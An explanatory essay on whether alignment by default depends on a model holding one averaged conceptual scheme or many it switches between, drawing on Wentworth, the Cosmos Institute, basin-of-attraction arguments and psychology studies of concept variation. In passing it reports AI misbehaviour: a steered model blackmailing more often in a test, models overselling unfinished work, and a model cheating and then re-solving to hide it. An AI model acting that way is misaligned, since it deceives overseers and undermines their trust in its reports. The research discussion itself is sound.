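# Does alignment by default need one shared conceptual scheme, or many a model can switch between?

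## What do "alignment by default" and "conceptual scheme" mean?

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what people want it to pursue. Much of the field assumes that alignment takes deliberate effort, and that a capable system built without that effort may well pursue something else. Alignment by default is the more hopeful claim that ordinary training on human data leaves an AI pursuing roughly what people want, without special alignment work. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks whether aligned AI would result if deep learning kept improving as researchers added data and computing power, tried out designs and kept whatever seemed to work.

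Developers can still try to steer a system that is aligned by "default". Wentworth's scenario includes a stage in which they train on data about what humans want, and every company that sells an AI assistant now does something similar. But the scenario includes no method for finding human values inside the system and confirming that the system acts on them. "Roughly" is also a loose word. A system could serve nearly everybody well on most matters and still side with one group wherever people disagree. How often that happens, and which group the system favors, depends on what it learned from human data about the concepts people use.

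### From text predictor to assistant

The systems in question are large language models, which developers build in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer gathers a huge body of text (books, news articles, computer code, web forum conversations), gives the model the opening of a document, and adjusts the model to predict what comes next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

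Predicting text well requires understanding people as well as grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story that a base model helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. Continuing the story sensibly requires some grasp of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a forum. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards being able to simulate personas, meaning characters with their own traits and values. Some are real people and some are fictional, including fictional AIs.

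A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer lays out the input as a dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant, and the model writes the Assistant's next turn. In post-training, developers go further and adjust the model itself on dialogues of this form, reinforcing replies that are helpful and accurate and weakening those that are false or harmful. The Assistant is the persona that users normally meet. Marks and colleagues warn against confusing the character with the network that produces it, much as one would not confuse David with the author of the story. (They also hold a stronger view, that post-training mainly selects and refines a character out of those that pretraining supplied.)

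### What a conceptual scheme is

Conceptual schemes are usually described as ways of organizing experience, systems of categories, or points of view from which people or cultures look at things. Davidson collected these descriptions in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* in order to attack the idea. Wang, in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, replies that the attack works only against one version, inherited from the philosopher W. V. Quine, which separates a scheme from the content it organizes.

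A more modest definition avoids that dispute. On this definition, a conceptual scheme is the distinctions a person or model draws, how similar they take things to be, and how they evaluate those things. Two people have different schemes if they sort the same cases differently, or if they sort them the same way but care about them differently.

People who share the word "family" can disagree about what counts as one. For Pew Research Center's *The Decline of Marriage And Rise of New Families* (2010), interviewers asked Americans which of seven living arrangements were families. A married couple with children was accepted by 99%, a married couple without children by 88%, a single parent with a child by 86% and an unmarried couple with a child by 80%. Support dropped to 63% for a same-sex couple raising a child, 45% for a same-sex couple without children and 43% for an unmarried man and woman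 living together without children. Languages also group relatives differently. In the Hawaiian kinship system, a person uses the same word for their mother, aunts and uncles' wives, while English has separate words for mother and aunt.

Similarity is how close things are to one another within the concept. Pets are a good example. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. pet owners say their pets are as much...* (2023) found that about half of owners consider their pets as much a part of the family as its human members. The rest presumably place them further out. Friends are another example. *How Black Americans define family* (Cox, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% of Black adults in the United States consider someone family who is not related to them by birth, marriage or law, compared with 63% of other adults. But that gap reflects people's circumstances as well as their concepts,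 since someone may have no such friend and still agree that such a friend would count.

A conceptual scheme also includes evaluations. In the 2010 survey, 83% felt "very obligated" to help a parent in need, 55% a stepparent and 39% a best friend. For these people, family partly means those who can call on them for money or care.

People can also share one part of a scheme and differ on another. In 2010, 46% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats counted a same-sex couple raising a child as a family. Yet 76% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats named their own family as the most important thing in their lives. So two people can agree that family matters most and disagree about which households are families. A model that had learned only the high value people place on family would still not know whether many households count as one.

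Which scheme, if any, is correct is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relativists think values and judgements depend on things such as conceptual schemes, cultures and languages. A person can describe how schemes vary without being a relativist.

### Having a concept, predicting it, acting on it

"The model understands what people mean by family" could be a claim about any of three abilities.

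Having a concept means being able to draw the distinction oneself. Someone who has the concept of family can judge whether a household she has never encountered is a family, is not one, or is a borderline case. For a neural network, researchers usually want something easier to check, so they look for a simple embedding, an easily identified place or direction inside the model that represents the concept.

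Predicting how others apply a concept is a different skill from applying it yourself. A demographer might know from Pew's 2010 tables that 80% of adults under 30 counted a same-sex couple with children as a family, and that 37% of those aged 65 and over did. She could fill in a plausible questionnaire for either group even if she agreed with neither.

Acting on a concept means letting it determine what one does, such as driving across the country because a stepfather is ill. A person who ticks "very obligated" on a form but stays at home has not acted on the concept of obligation.

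Each ability can occur without the others. Wentworth imagines a simulation of some humans that tracks every molecule in them. It would predict anything they said or did about their families, but it would contain no simple representation of "family" or "what these people value", so it would not have those concepts in the embedding sense. It is also possible to have a concept without acting on it, as when a novelist uses a fine grasp of cruelty to write a convincing villain. Alignment by default is ultimately a claim about acting, whereas pretraining rewards prediction. Whether pretraining also produces simple embeddings is an empirical question, and whether the finished assistant acts on them is a further one.

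### The averaged picture and the switchable picture

Suppose a model has learned from the writing of millions of people whose schemes differ. What has it ended up with?

On the averaged picture, training gives the model a single scheme, blended from all the people whose text it learned from. A prompt supplies facts about the case, but it does not change the standard the model applies to them. Suppose the training text matched the American public of 2010, and someone asks the model whether a same-sex couple raising a child is a family. The model might give a lukewarm yes, which averages people's verdicts into one that perhaps nobody held. Or it might say yes 63 times in 100, which reflects how often people gave each answer. Either way, the blend stays the same whoever seems to be asking.

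On the switchable picture, the model holds many schemes, and the context decides which one is in use or how much each contributes. In symbols:

p(answer | context) = Σₖ wₖ(context) × pₖ(answer)

The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives a certain answer in a certain context. The context is everything in the model's input, including the question, any instructions and the conversation so far. The letter k numbers the schemes, and Σₖ means "add up over all of them". The term pₖ(answer) is the probability of that answer to the question if the model used only scheme k. The weight wₖ(context) is the share that scheme k gets in this context. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

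The 2010 figures can illustrate the formula. Scheme 1 stands for adults under 30, who had a 0.80 chance of calling the same-sex couple with a child a family, and scheme 2 for those 65 and over, who had a 0.37 chance. These schemes are crude, because people within each age group disagree a lot. With equal weights, the model's probability of answering yes is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.585. If the prompt reads like a letter from a pensioner and the weight on scheme 2 rises to 0.9, the probability drops to 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.413, even though neither scheme has changed.

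So the sum alone does not distinguish a switchable model from an averaged one. If the weights never changed, the formula would give one fixed blend for each question, and on a single question the result would be indistinguishable from that of an averaged model of the 63-in-100 kind. Several questions in one conversation could still reveal the difference. Suppose two schemes have equal weight, and one counts every borderline household as a family while the other counts none. Once a switchable model has classified one such household as a family, it will keep doing so, because its first answer is now part of the context and has shifted the weights. An averaged model that answers yes half the time will give conflicting answers on about half of all pairs of cases.

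Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, use nearly this formula as an engineering tool. They prompt an unchanged language model with persona descriptions and train a small separate network to set each persona's weight based on the context. For example, critics write a larger share of the reviews for an art-house film than for an action film, so the "critic" persona should get more weight when the title is obscure. Because the separate network supplies the weights, the method works whether or not the language model contains such weights itself.

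In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that the model itself gives each scheme a weight, and that context changes these weights according to Bayes' theorem. A scheme starts with some prior weight, and each piece of context raises that weight according to how much more probable the text is under this scheme than under its rivals. If a scheme starts at 1% and each example in the prompt is three times as probable under it as under the alternative, its weight is about 8% after two examples, 45% after four and 71% after five. The weight rises slowly at first and then quickly. Bigelow and colleagues found similar S-shaped curves when they filled prompts with yes-or-no answers in the voice of, for example, a narcissist. However, each added example counted for less than the one before, so a real model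 needs more examples than this calculation suggests. They had also chosen behaviours for which they expected a large shift.

A network can learn to work this way if its training data have the right structure. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on sequences of dice rolls. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of loaded dice, and the model was not told which. The trained models had an internal direction for each die, and their internal state was a weighted combination of these directions, with weights close to the exact Bayesian probabilities. Because the data were built as a mixture, this result does not show how a large model represents human moral vocabulary. The researchers also tested dice that were not in the training set. Models trained on a sufficiently varied set could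 often handle these too, using a part of their internal state nearly independent of the stored directions. By analogy, a model that switches between conceptual schemes might work out one it never stored, in which case the formula, with its fixed list of schemes, would be incomplete.

A scheme also doesn't have to belong to a character. In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) prefer the term "perspective" to "persona" because a log file or a program written by thousands of people carries a perspective but has no persona behind it.

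An intermediate possibility is that the schemes share a core and vary around it. On core cases every pₖ(answer) is the same, so the weights drop out of the sum and it makes no difference which scheme the context favours. The married couple with children, accepted by 99%, is such a case, at least among Americans in 2010. Further from the core, the schemes diverge and the weights begin to matter. Only evidence about people can settle how much of morality resembles the married couple and how much resembles the unmarried pair without children, on whom respondents split 43 to 54.

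What people most need to know about a model depends on which picture is right. If a model has one scheme, they need to know whose it is: whether the blend represents everybody fairly, leans towards those who write the most, or matches no actual person. The answer is the same in every conversation. If a model has many schemes, there is no single owner to identify, and the more urgent question is which scheme the model will use at a given moment. Kovač and colleagues argue that nobody can use a language model without inducing some perspective. Even a bare question, then, brings some scheme into use, and the one a model uses when the prompt names none is its default scheme. The other schemes differ in reachability, which is how much prompting or further training it takes to bring one into use. A single sentence in the prompt might be enough to bring out a scheme on which theft is admirable,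 or it might take thousands of training examples.

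## What do the arguments for alignment by default assume about a model's concepts?

People who expect alignment by default think the conceptual scheme a model falls back on will be a good one. Their reasons differ, and each assumes something different about the model's concepts. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth split his argument into steps, put probabilities on them, and gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working.

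### Why "tree" is easy to find inside a network

Wentworth starts from the point that good prediction isn't enough for alignment. In his example, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans would predict everything they do, but anyone who wanted a machine to serve those humans' values would still have to specify which part of the simulation corresponds to the values. Wentworth calls this pointing to values and thinks it is the hard part. Getting a model to contain the values is easier, because any sufficiently good predictor of people has to contain them.

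A molecular simulation of a forest likewise contains every tree but no simple marker for any of them. Yet researchers do find such markers in neural networks trained only to predict. Sometimes a single neuron responds to trees, and sometimes a direction in the combined activity of a few neurons does. This happens across a fair range of network designs and datasets, so Wentworth doubts that it depends on anything very special about the networks.

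His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information that matters at a distance, drops the rest, and comes out much the same however one defines "distance". An oak's height and rough shape affect someone standing fifty metres away, but the position of each molecule in its bark does not, because the random motion of the air in between wipes out any trace of it. Such summaries are useful to a predictor with limited capacity. The molecular simulation can do without them only because it can track everything. So different learners that face the same world should settle on many of the same concepts.

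Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with this part in a comment on Wentworth's post, but he thought naturalness came in degrees. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it never occurs to them, whereas "tree" occurs to them at once. In his example of why this matters for pointing, a stranger who doesn't speak your language points at one power outlet and then another. You will conclude that he means power outlets, although he could equally mean places one shouldn't touch with a screwdriver. Two examples are enough because the first concept is much more prominent than the second.

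Are human values prominent in that way? Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction just as "tree" is, and that humans have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. A branching pattern isn't a separate object. It is one component of the information that "tree" sums up, and values would be one component of what "human" sums up. On this basis he gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, neural networks included, end up with a simple embedding of human values. (He later clarified that he is much less confident that values themselves are a natural abstraction than that the things people value are.)

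Byrnes was more doubtful, because "human values" could mean at least two things. It could mean what an ideal philosopher would endorse after a very long period of reflection, which Byrnes said he wouldn't recognise if he saw ten examples of it, or it could mean whatever people use the phrase for. A model trained on text will certainly have learned the second meaning, but Byrnes called it a mess of contradictory things and expected an AI that maximised it to produce a lot of performative virtue and in-group signalling. His objection doesn't affect the point about pointing, but it challenges the step before it, because the concept easiest to find under the name "human values" may not be one that anybody should want a powerful system to act on.

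### How poor feedback could teach good values

A concept that a model uses only for prediction doesn't yet guide its actions. In Wentworth's next step, developers train a system on data about what people want, but such data are always a proxy. Ratings, for example, record what raters approved of, and raters overlook mistakes and enjoy flattery, so a system that fits the ratings perfectly has learned to please raters.

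Wentworth suggests that bad data might help. Suppose the ratings are so noisy that they fit people's real values about as well as they fit the raters' habits. Suppose also that the system starts with access to a predictor that already has a simple embedding of human values. Then the easiest way for the system to score well is to use that embedding, which would make real human values "a proxy for our proxy of human values".

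This works only if the data are good enough to indicate human values but bad enough to hide the details of how the developers collected them. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

A small calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of where it closes. Suppose the model already has the concept of human values, and it would take K more bits of information to specify the raters' habits than to specify that concept. Suppose the two disagree about a fraction d of cases, and a fraction ε of the ratings are random slips. Labels on which the two agree provide no evidence either way. Averaged over all labels, the evidence in favour of the raters' habits is

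bits per label = d × (1 − 2ε) × log₂((1 − ε)/ε)

With d = 2% and ε = 30%, that comes to about 0.01 bits per label. If K is 1,000 bits, the raters' habits become the better explanation after about 100,000 labels. If the raters err only 5% of the time, it takes about 13,000. So with more careful data collection, the raters' habits become the better explanation after fewer labels.

K matters even more than noise. The 1,000-bit figure assumes that the model has to learn the raters' habits from scratch. But a language model has been trained on text about courtiers who flatter kings and students who guess what the examiner wants to hear. If it already has the concept "what raters like", and that concept is a thousand times less prominent than "what people value", then K is only about 10 bits and the window closes after roughly 1,000 labels, even with the noisy data. A model that predicts people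 well will also have concepts for what people say they value, probably a separate one for each of many groups. Feedback consists of what people say, so some of these concepts may fit it better than real values do.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, restated Wentworth's argument in terms of learning theory. If human values are simple to describe given everything else the model knows, the model needs fewer labels to learn them. She thought this was right and important, but pointed out that the model always needs some labels. Some assumption has to connect the labels to the values, and that assumption can be wrong.

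Wentworth expected most training objectives to miss the window, because they are so far from human values that even a little data would reveal the difference. His limited hope rested on trial and error, in which developers try many objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do roughly what people want. He also expected this process to go wrong through deception, though not necessarily because an AI set out to deceive anyone. If developers keep whatever looks good to them, they are selecting systems for looking good, and the scenario gives them no way to tell which of those systems are good.

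He put the chance of success at this step at 10–20%, assuming the simple embedding exists. Multiplying by 70% gives 7–14%, which matches his overall figure of about 10%. He roughly halved that figure for the long run, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors and nobody could be sure it was aligned. These are one person's judgements from 2020, before anyone had sold a chat assistant to millions of people, but they are still useful for seeing where he located the difficulty. He thought the system would probably have the concept but probably wouldn't end up using it.

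### Norms inherited from text

The Cosmos Institute, a non-profit that works on philosophy and AI, published a more hopeful case in 2026 under almost the same title, *Alignment By Default?*. The Institute accepts the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, as a point of logic. It disputes how many people use the thesis, which is to infer that an AI will be misaligned unless someone solves a very hard problem. The Institute thinks this inference fits a machine given an objective to maximise. But language models acquired their abilities by predicting what people write.

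The Institute claims that a model trained this way inherits a "normative prior", a rough sense of what people do, what counts as a reasonable answer, and how concepts like help and harm relate to each other. The model picks this up because the people who wrote the text cared about these distinctions. For example, an accusation calls for a response, and an excuse admits that there is a standard but asks for an exception. A model that ignored such things would be bad at predicting the next line of an argument. The Institute concedes that these norms are thin, and that a model may learn them without learning thick ones, such as a full view of what is fair. It suggests that thin and thick norms lie on a continuum. That is a large step, which the essay offers as a possibility without arguing for it at length.

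On this view, post-training selects from what a model learned in pretraining. A base model represents helpfulness well, but whether it produces helpful text depends on the prompt. Developers shift its usual output towards helpful text. In the formula Σₖ wₖ(context) × pₖ(answer), they change the weights wₖ but not the schemes.

Some of the Institute's evidence does suggest that pretraining supplies a lot of recognisably human material. The Institute cites a March 2026 study that compared how well base models and their post-trained versions predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with many rounds, where people reward and retaliate, base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Post-trained models did better in one-shot games, where people behave more as game theory recommends. The Institute also cites Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which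 found internal patterns that correspond to emotions. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model blackmail more often in a test, and Anthropic traces such patterns to pretraining.

Retaliation and desperate blackmail seem out of place in a case for alignment by default, but the Institute acknowledges that models "inherit all of us" and expects only partial alignment by default. It compares the reported misbehaviour of recent models, such as overselling unfinished work and cutting corners, to that of overworked and badly supervised employees. It hopes that what works for employees, such as better review and incentives, will work for models too. It also cites a 2024 study which found that models tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour when later training contradicts what developers taught them in post-training. This supports the idea that post-training only selects, but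 it also means that the selection may not hold. The Institute agrees that hostile further training can undo the selection with surprisingly little data.

The essay considers the objection that a perfect simulator of human norms isn't bound by them, just as an actor who can play a saint and a villain equally well isn't a saint because of it. The Institute replies that a simulator trained on the full range of human moral life has internalised the structure that makes post-training work. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that pretraining contributes nothing, because post-training couldn't select a good character if the model had no idea what one was like. But post-training still has to select that character, and the model has to keep to it. The Institute also claims that norms shape what a model is most likely to produce when nobody is steering it. That would make a good character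 easier to select, but the claim needs its own evidence.

It also says that two findings would count against its view. The first is that base models show no tendency towards human behaviour that varies with the prompt's framing. The second is that post-training aligns an agent that had no human data (no language, demonstrations or human reward signals) as readily as it aligns a language model. Neither test puts the view at much risk. Base models clearly respond to framing, and a model that becomes villainous when the prompt sets up a villain passes the first test as well as one that becomes helpful. The second experiment is hard to picture, since nearly all post-training relies on human signals of some kind. Both would test whether pretraining contributes something, but not whether the default scheme is good.

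The essay implies a better test that it doesn't list. If the Institute is right, some improvement in alignment should come "for free" as models grow and pretraining gets richer. Researchers could give models of several sizes the same post-training and see whether the larger ones behave better. Comparing commercial models can't settle the question because, as the Institute points out, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more aligned than Claude 3 Sonnet, the cause could be richer pretraining, more careful data curation or other interventions.

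### Starting close enough

The arguments from Wentworth and the Cosmos Institute both require training to get a model's values roughly right. Another argument, meant to weaken this requirement, is that a model that starts close enough to alignment will move closer. The usual image is a basin of attraction, a valley where a ball dropped anywhere inside rolls to the bottom.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the original version of this argument for corrigible AIs, which accept correction from their overseers and help with it. Such an AI may be somewhat mistaken about what its overseer wants, but it knows that the overseer would like the mistake fixed. It will therefore prefer to build successors that understand this better, so a range of imperfect starting points leads to the same result.

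Dearnaley (2024), in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction*, extended this to any AI that is nearly aligned. The AI has to grasp four things:

- Fallible humans gave it its goals, so the goals may be wrong.
- Humans would want its goals to match theirs.
- That match is the correct design, and any mismatch is a flaw to fix.
- Where its wishes and theirs conflict, it should do what they want.

Dearnaley notes that he can state all four in 231 words, a tiny part of the exabytes of information people have about what humans want. He also asked GPT-4 whether humans who had built an AI with the wrong goals would want it to notice and correct them. It answered yes and listed methods, which he took as a sign that GPT-4 was already inside the basin.

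The answer shows that GPT-4 could state the facts, but not whether it would act on them. Dearnaley takes up that question in a follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, which lists what the process needs. The AI must be willing to change its goals, although such a change will always look like a bad idea by its current goals. It must understand that people want it aligned, and it must already care about that before the process starts. The repeated changes must also make net progress, which he compares to a large scientific research project.

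Dearnaley's follow-up argues that the concept of purpose a model learns from human text is mostly a concept for evolved creatures, who reasonably look after themselves. He wants the AI to see its own purpose as a tool's, which comes from its maker. He expects an AI trained on human text to think like a human by default, and perhaps to fail at this step unless developers take care to emphasise it in training. The basin argument therefore assumes less about the model's concepts than Wentworth does in one respect, since a complete grasp of human values can come later. But it also needs the model to see its purpose as a tool's, a way of thinking about oneself that human text rarely supplies.

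Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks that testing and fixing will clear up the visible problems and then stop making progress. He compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

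One of Gillen's examples of a hidden flaw, drawn from human psychology, is about the content of a concept. A person behaves well by asking what her mentor would approve of, but once she knows the mentor's blind spots, she can do things the mentor would never notice. In the situations anyone had tested, "what my mentor would approve of" and "what my mentor wants" gave the same answers. Gillen concludes that building AI by this kind of iteration is almost guaranteed to fail. He also admits that someone looking for subtle flaws may find too many implausible ones and overestimate the risk.

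Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, notes that overseers may overrate the ideology of their time, or not want to hear arguments against it. An AI that keeps improving its idea of what they want will reproduce these flaws. A good outcome would require a second basin, around the overseers' true values, that draws both the people and the AI out of their mistakes. Dai doesn't know whether this basin exists. If it does, Christiano's reason for preferring corrigible AIs gets weaker, because other designs could then succeed with imperfect values too.

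### The premises

Stripped of their differences, the arguments draw on five claims about a model's concepts.

1. A good scheme is present. Among the things the model has learned is a scheme that would serve people well if the model acted on it.
2. Something can point to it. Further training, or the AI's own reasoning, can single this scheme out from the rest.
3. No rival scheme fits the training data as well.
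4. It becomes the default, so that the model acts on it when the prompt names no scheme.
5. It stays in use in new situations, under pressure and through further training.

| Premise | Wentworth | Cosmos Institute | Basin of attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A good scheme is present | Needs it, as a concept of human values | Needs it, among many bad ones | Needs only a small part at first: what the makers want, and that the AI may be mistaken about it |
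| 2. Something can point to it | Needs it; a simple embedding does the job | Needs it; post-training does the selecting | Needs it; the AI works out the rest by reasoning |
| 3. No rival fits as well | Needs it; this is the narrow window | Needs it but hardly discusses it | Needs a weaker form; the AI can repair small errors, but not a wrong idea of whom to serve |
| 4. It becomes the default | Needs it; this is where most of his doubt lies | Needs it; this is the main claim | Needs it from the start, because the AI must already care |
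| 5. It stays in use | Needs it in the long run, when the AI helps design successors | Needs it in ordinary use; sets deliberate misuse aside | Needs it through every round of revision |

Some of the premises depend more than others on whether a model holds one scheme or many. An averaged model satisfies the last two almost automatically, because it uses the same blend everywhere. The harder requirement is the earlier one, that the blend itself be good. It is much easier to believe that a switchable model has a good scheme among its many, but training could select one of the others, or the model could switch to one afterwards.

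### Knowing without caring

The best-known objection to these arguments is that an AI can know human values perfectly well and not act on them. Suppose training accidentally leaves a capable system with a slightly wrong goal. The system understands exactly what its developers intended, but it judges plans by its own goal and treats the developers' intentions only as facts about people who might interfere. On this view, better concepts make the problem worse, because a system that understands people is better at telling them what they want to hear.

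Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, give a reason to expect this gap in AIs even though most humans don't have it. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that human empathy began as a shortcut. People seem to imagine what others feel with some of the same machinery that produces their own feelings, so seeing someone in pain makes them wince. Evolution could reuse that machinery because people have the same kind of brain as the people whose feelings they imagine. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, has no humanlike brain to reuse, so an AI can learn to model people's pain without anything like wincing.

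*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same material, adds that a little caring wouldn't help much. A very powerful AI would bring about the outcome it most prefers, and people would flourish only if that were part of the outcome. The AI would therefore have to care about them "in precisely the right way".

The Cosmos Institute replies that a language model may be unable to know norms and remain indifferent to them. Its competence consists in applying them, because the meaning of a word depends on how people use it. That seems too strong. A con man makes his living by knowing exactly what a promise commits people to. He has mastered the norm without being bound by it, and a model that can write his lines has mastered it in the same way.

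A more promising reply, which the Institute attributes to others, is that pretraining gives a model an understanding of what developers want before it has any goals of its own. If so, the model has no alien goal for that understanding to serve, and post-training can attach its behaviour directly to a concept it already has. But post-training may not do this, because it rewards whatever earns good ratings, and a system can earn them either by acting on its concept of what people want or by using that concept to work out what the raters will like. Wentworth's 10–20% is in effect an estimate of how often a system ends up acting on the concept.

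It also matters what is supposed to do the caring. A base model doesn't seem to have a goal beyond predicting text, so it is a little odd to ask whether it cares. The people and characters it simulates do care about things, and most care about other people to some degree. If post-training mainly selects a character, as in the persona selection model, it could select one who already cares about others. This makes Yudkowsky and Soares's point about brains less decisive, because the model would be copying how caring people behave and wouldn't need to evolve empathy afresh. However, the con man would still be among the characters that post-training could select.

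The standard of caring in precisely the right way applies to an AI that is free to remake the world as it likes. Christiano's corrigible AI doesn't have to meet it, since people can still correct its mistakes. But it does have to care about being correctable, and Gillen's ship example is a reason to doubt that this would last long.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos, then its most capable model, had in rare cases reached an answer by a method it wasn't allowed to use, then solved the problem again by a permitted method so that nobody would notice. The Cosmos Institute takes this human kind of corner-cutting as a sign that the model absorbed human norms along with the human habit of evading them. It is also a clear example for those who object that knowing a norm isn't the same as caring about it, because covering up a broken rule requires knowing the rule. Both readings can be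 true. The Institute can fairly claim that Mythos had a scheme that forbids cheating and could use it, since it usually followed the rules. If a model can switch between schemes, the objection becomes a question of how often, and in which situations, it acts on that scheme rather than using it only to predict what will get it caught.

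## How far do people's concepts differ, and does the average match anyone?

The arguments for alignment by default use phrases like "human values" and "what people want" as if everyone meant the same thing by them. If a model averages people's concepts into a single scheme, the quality of that scheme depends on how much the people who wrote its training text differ, and on what averaging does to those differences. Psychologists have studied both, mostly with more ordinary concepts than justice or harm.

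### Counting the variants of an ordinary noun

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a penguin is more similar to a chicken or to a whale. They recruited participants through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half judged ten animals, from finches to whales, and half judged ten politicians, from Abraham Lincoln to Donald Trump. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and chose the more similar item from each of the 36 possible pairs of the other nine. Every pair came up twice. On every trial, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

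People who share a concept of a finch can still answer differently if they slip or guess. When a pair was repeated, participants gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of them were not guessing. Marti and colleagues estimate that agreement between people averages 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. They take this to mean that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree.

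The 50% figure is probably not the plain rate at which two people agree. If a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half. So 33% can't be plain agreement. An average of 50% would require an even split on every question, but presumably nearly everyone thinks a robin is more like a finch than a whale is. The measure must discount some of the agreement, perhaps the part expected by chance. If so, the gap between 88% and 50% looks larger than it is.

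The better evidence comes from sorting people into groups. For each target word, Marti and colleagues looked for groups whose members answered alike, without fixing the number of groups in advance. A single group would predict individual answers badly, but a separate group for each person would explain nothing, even though it would predict every answer perfectly. Their method, the Chinese restaurant process, adds people one at a time. Each person usually joins an existing group, with a preference for larger ones, and occasionally starts a new one. With the researchers' settings, the fiftieth person starts a new group with probability 1/50. The method then revises these groups wherever a different grouping predicts the answers better. The researchers set the expected rate of slips from the 88% figure, so that ordinary inconsistency wouldn't create extra groups.

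In samples of up to about 100 people per word, people fell into 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people were in the same group was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. So for most of these words, two random people are more likely than not to have measurably different versions of the concept.

A sample of 100 will miss rare variants. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula from ecologists, who use it to work out how many species live in a forest from the number they saw only once or twice. Its basic form is

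estimated total = observed groups + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where n is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member, and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose that 90 people form ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula gives 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. The researchers used a refined version that also counts groups of three and four, and got estimates from about 5 to 50. They summarise the result as at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns.

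Participants had little idea how many people shared their answers. They guessed that about two thirds would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave, and their guesses rose only when actual agreement passed about 80%. People who rate a model's replies, or write the instructions for raters, presumably misjudge agreement in the same way.

In a second experiment, Marti and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about features instead of questions about similarity. Sixteen people suggested adjectives, and 1,000 others then judged whether each adjective applied to two of the animals or two of the politicians. They gave the same answer to a repeated question 86% of the time, and fell into 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that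 Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. The researchers acknowledge that some of this could be disagreement about the word "interesting".

All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers call them relatively homogeneous. Ten items and a list of adjectives also capture little of what anyone knows about whales, so a longer test or a more varied sample would probably find more variants. But the method may also exaggerate the number of variants, because it always sorts people into groups. It would find groups even if people were spread along a continuum with no gaps, and the count would then depend partly on how finely the researchers could divide that continuum with the data they had.

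Judgements about finches are not moral judgements either. People's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals, which suggests that contested concepts vary more. Banks, Borghi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus Paper*, also report that abstract concepts vary more across people and cultures than concrete ones. The figures for animals are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much people differ about fairness and harm, which are abstract.

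### The average person

Psychologists used to average out such differences. They asked people how similar various things were, averaged the ratings for each pair, and drew a map for the "average person" that placed similar things close together. Tucker and Messick (1963), in *An Individual Differences Model for Multidimensional Scaling*, warned that such results "may not describe very accurately the consistent responses of each individual".

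Messick asked more than 800 students how similar 20 political leaders were in their political thinking. The average map of 267 Democrats was essentially identical to that of 464 Republicans. The students may all have seen the leaders the same way, or they may have differed a lot within each party and averaging had hidden their differences. Nobody could tell which from the two maps, and sorting the students by party in advance would reveal their differences only if those differences followed party lines.

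Tucker and Messick's solution was to let the ratings show how many viewpoints there were. Twenty leaders make 190 pairs, so each student's ratings form a column of 190 numbers. The method looks for a few basic columns that, in different proportions, can rebuild everybody's:

rating of pair j by person i ≈ Σₘ bᵢₘ × zⱼₘ

Here zⱼₘ is how far apart the pair is when seen from viewpoint m, and bᵢₘ is how strongly person i holds that viewpoint. If one viewpoint is enough, the average describes everyone, apart from noise. Otherwise, each viewpoint needs its own map.

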